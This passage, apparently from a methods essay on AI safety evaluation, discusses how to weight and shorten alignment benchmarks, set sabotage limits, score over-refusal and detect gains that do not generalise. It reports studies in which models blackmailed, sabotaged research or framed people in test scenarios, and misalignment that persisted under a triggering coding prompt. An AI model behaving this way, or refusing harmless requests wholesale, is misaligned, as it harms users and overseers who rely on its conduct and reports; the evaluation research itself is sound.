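Automatic screening for faulty items needs similar care. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) uses correlations between items to find questions with errors. It assumes that the total score contains all the information in the answers about an AI model's ability, and proves that this implies a single latent dimension. In a formative set, a weak correlation is a reason to check an item but not to delete it.

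Health researchers have met this difficulty with questionnaires about behaviour. *The validity of the diabetes self-management questionnaire (DSMQ) in Hungarian patients* warns that routine use of alpha, factor analysis or item response theory can lead researchers to discard suitable items from an index. *Knowledge, risk perception and household practices related to indoor chemical pollution* reports an alpha of only 0.258 for an index of safe household practices. The researchers kept the index because its behaviours were not meant to be interchangeable. They reported protective and polluting behaviours separately, and found that an index with more balanced weights correlated with the original at 0.992. They acknowledge that these checks can't replace comparing the index with observed behaviour or measured pollution.

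Kruasom lists the evidence that does bear on causal-formative indicators, including content coverage, the relevance of each indicator, relations with outside variables, and how much the results change when one indicator is missing. For an alignment score, the last check would mean recalculating the ranking of AI models without each part in turn. If removing the sabotage score changes the ranking, readers need to see that score separately.

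#### Weights and minimums

A plain average of benchmark scores gives more weight to behaviours that more of the benchmarks measure. Five of Fonseca Rivera and colleagues' eight benchmarks reward refusals, and only one penalises unnecessary ones. Suppose a developer makes an AI model more cautious and raises each of the five refusal scores by ten points. The average of the eight still rises if the score for harmless requests falls by less than 50 points. An evaluator who uses that average should be able to justify giving unnecessary refusals so little weight.

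Different weights suit different uses. A company that runs a customer helpline might give over-refusal a large weight, while one that gives an AI agent control of its servers might care mostly about sabotage. Both can use the same results if the evaluation reports a profile, meaning a separate score for each part. A profile also shows errors that cancel in a total. If a shortened evaluation overestimates honesty by ten points and underestimates privacy by ten, the average of the two is still correct. *Coresets Before Score Sets* (2026) makes this point about capability benchmarks and measures the error in each category as well as overall.

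Some failures are too serious for good behaviour elsewhere to offset. For these, an evaluator can set a separate limit, such as requiring a sabotage rate below 1% whatever the other scores are. Checking that an AI model meets such a limit takes many runs. A model that commits no sabotage in 25 independent runs could still have a true rate of 11%, the upper end of a one-sided 95% interval. Lowering that upper end to 1% takes about 300 runs without sabotage. A short adaptive test can rank AI models, but it can't establish that a serious failure is rare enough to meet the limit.

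Taking the minimum score suits cases where one failure is enough to cause harm. Multiplying scores is easier to justify when harm requires several conditions at once. In *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) multiply scores for misaligned motive, harmful capability and evasion of monitoring because they expect loss of control only when all three occur together. Suppose one AI model has risk scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, and another has 0.5 on all three. The first has the higher average (0.63 against 0.50) but the lower product (0.08 against 0.125).

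Across 13 AI models, the product of the three scores correlated at 0.84 with failure rates in simulated long tasks. The 95% interval runs from about 0.54 to 0.95, so the relationship is real, but its strength is uncertain. A plain average of the three scores might correlate just as well, so the justification for multiplying them still comes mainly from the theory.

### Mixed sets

Many evaluations will probably contain several reflective clusters that together make up a broader formative construct. An evaluator can then sample items within the honesty cluster, but can't drop the whole cluster just because the sabotage cluster better predicts some other outcome. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues' separate 25-item tests follow this design. When they spread the same number of items over all eight benchmarks in one pooled test, the rank correlation for TruthfulQA fell from 0.73 to 0.60.

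Evaluators have to settle the direction of scoring before they shorten the test. Reversing the scores on OR-Bench-Hard, which rewards answers, raises the average correlation among OR-Bench-Hard, HarmBench and SORRY-Bench from −0.18 to 0.78. It also makes the average of the three easier to recover from a short test. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that a ranking from 25 adaptively chosen items correlated with the full ranking at 0.79 before the reversal and at 0.96 after it. With 25 random items, the same reversal raised recovery of the average of all eight benchmarks from 0.65 to 0.82, more than any of their methods for choosing items did.

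But the reversed average measures strictness, which is not the same as safety. An AI model that refuses everything is stricter than one that refuses every harmful request and answers every harmless one, though both refuse all the harmful requests.

| AI model | Average with published scoring | Average with OR-Bench-Hard reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses everything | 67 | 100 |
| Refuses only harmful requests | 100 | 67 |

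The reversed average measures a model's tendency to refuse, but it is a bad basis for choosing a product because it ranks the useless model first. The published average doesn't isolate that tendency, since a score of 67 could come from a model that refuses everything or from one that handles two thirds of each set correctly. Reporting separate refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests avoids both problems. If a buyer needs a single number, the evaluator can add a composite with stated weights.

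An evaluator who reports clusters separately should also test the links between them, such as whether a change in honesty goes with a change in sabotage, and whether this still holds among AI models of similar size. If the link is stable, results on one cluster can help predict results on the other. Without a stable link, a good honesty score doesn't justify running fewer sabotage tests.

### When developers train on the benchmark

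If a benchmark is reflective, training that improves the disposition it measures should also improve results on items the developer never saw. If it is formative, training can improve one part of the benchmark without improving the others. In either case, training can also change the answers to particular prompts and nothing else.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes an evaluation at Anthropic that put Claude Sonnet 4 in fictional situations where it could blackmail somebody, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. Training the model on replies in which it behaved well in similar situations reduced its misalignment rate only from 22% to 15%. Training on replies that also discussed the model's ethics and values reduced the rate to about 3%, and a larger set of these replies reduced it to about 1%. But training on situations like those in the evaluation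 did not reduce misalignment on separate automated audits.

Another training set contained conversations in which a user asked for advice about an ethical dilemma. Training on it produced the same improvement on the evaluation with about one twenty-eighth as much data, and the model also did better on a broader alignment assessment. The evaluation scores alone could not distinguish the two methods. The wider improvement suggests that the advice data changed something common to the different situations, although that could be several overlapping habits rather than one disposition.

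A problem can persist even when the standard test no longer detects it. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes a version of GPT-4o that developed broad misalignment after training on insecure code and was then trained on 10,000 examples of helpful, honest and harmless behaviour. It gave almost no misaligned answers on the standard evaluation. But with a system prompt about coding, which resembled its insecure-code training, it still misbehaved substantially on two of the eight questions.

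Side effects can also be limited to one topic. In *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026), 31.2% of Llama-3.2-3B's answers to privacy questions were misaligned after training on well-behaved answers about privacy, compared with 13% after training on safety examples. According to the paper, general alignment evaluations may miss such an effect. A profile with a privacy score would be more likely to show it.

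An evaluator should keep some scenario families private and report gains on public and private families separately. If a new version of an AI model improves by 20 points on the public families and by two on the private ones, the public score no longer measures the disposition well, unless the private families have much lower loadings or little room to improve. In a formative evaluation, each part needs its own private prompts, because an improvement confined to sabotage is valuable only if it extends beyond the published sabotage prompts. Petrova and Burden suggest tracking successive releases to see whether progress in one category carries over to others, which would also provide evidence about structure.

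### When structural and predictive tests disagree

A set of benchmarks can fail to form a factor of its own and still contain information that a single overall score misses. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) shows this with a public leaderboard of 12 capability benchmarks. Four are "economic" benchmarks, which imitate paid professional work or multi-step tasks. Of 421 model configurations (each an AI model at a particular reasoning setting), 96 had scores on all 12 benchmarks.

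The structural test checked whether the four economic benchmarks form a separate factor after adjusting for release date. Under a rule that Zhu fixed in advance, the data supported only one factor, so the test found no separate economic factor. The predictive test held out one benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the other eleven, using either their average or three factors. For the economic benchmarks, the average explained 77% of the variance in held-out scores and the three factors explained 81%. Using the three factors instead of the average reduced the squared error by 0.037, with a 95% interval from 0.019 to 0.055.

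With 96 configurations, a second factor needs an eigenvalue above 1.57 to stand out from random data, and the observed value was 0.91. By contrast, the prediction test requires only a small, consistent improvement. Its result held for linear methods but reversed for methods based on decision trees. The three factors also predicted the other eight benchmarks better than the average did, so the extra information isn't specifically economic. Zhu kept the other three economic benchmarks in the data when predicting the fourth, so the test doesn't show whether the group as a whole adds anything.

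The structural test matters most when an evaluator wants to name a trait or argue that a score on some items justifies a prediction about others. The predictive test matters more for deciding whether to report a separate score, or whether an expensive benchmark repeats what cheaper ones already show. Zhu suggests that a benchmark that fails both tests only remeasures general progress. That rule is reasonable for capability leaderboards but risky for deciding which safety tests to delete, because honesty scores could predict sabotage scores across today's AI models but stop doing so when a developer changes its training.

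Neither test shows whether an AI model is safe to release, because both compare benchmark scores only with each other. A more relevant test would be whether the scores predict incidents, user complaints or behaviour in realistic trials. For failures that have never happened, evaluators have to combine such evidence with minimum scores and an argument about what causes the behaviour.

### A reporting checklist

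Readers can judge a claim about structure only if they know how the evaluator reached it. They also need to know whether the judges who scored the replies agree. Caban examined 55 papers on evaluating AI agents and found that 26 reported no measure of agreement corrected for chance. The papers were not a random sample, so the share in the whole field may differ. Caban proposes a minimum Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement between judges, of 0.70 for safety scoring and 0.80 where scores decide whether a product can be released. (It is unrelated to Cronbach's alpha.)

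A short report should cover:

- The claimed structure of every score, with the parts it covers, the direction of scoring, and the reasons for any weights or minimums.
- The rival models and the result that would count against each one, preferably written down before the analysis.
- The sample of AI models, including their families, sizes, release dates and settings, and the reason for each exclusion.
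- Every test run, including failures, with the smallest violation it could reliably detect and the agreement between judges.
- The data released, ideally each AI model's score on each item, with codes for scenario family and judge. If the prompts are private, the report should say who can inspect them and when they will become public.
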